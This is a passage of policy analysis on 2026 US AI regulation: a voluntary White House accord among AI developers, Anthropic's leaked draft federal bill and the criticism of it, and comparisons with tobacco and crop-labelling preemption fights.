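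Companies can also offer a voluntary agreement in place of a law. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it. Amodei described it as only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary agreements are most likely to weaken support for regulation when they cover most of an industry, as this one does.

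In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which two House members had introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluators and override the state laws on frontier AI. Under Anthropic's draft, however, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. To block a dangerous model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which must weigh the harm to the developer. The draft would also prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act on security and on models that escape their developer's control.

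Anthropic said it would revise its leaked draft AI safety bill after safety advocates protested (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, including ideas about pacing that were too new to put into legal language (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Amodei's November plan was much stricter. The criticism may have contributed to this, though he had already called for slower development in September. The plan met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

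The experience of tobacco and crop companies supports both sides of this argument. The federal law that Philip Morris supported probably helped Marlboro but still binds the company. American food companies got the weak national labelling rule they wanted in place of Vermont's. European seed companies also wanted one rule in place of many, but the rule they got was strict.

The two labelling and approval fights differed in who could block a decision. Cautious European governments could keep blocking crops until they got rules they liked, while Vermont had no way to stop Congress from overriding its law. California cannot stop Congress either, but its allies in the Senate can filibuster and hold out for a stricter AI law than the companies would choose. Trump can veto a law he thinks too strict. While the two sides disagree, the state laws remain in force and developers can keep training stronger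 models.
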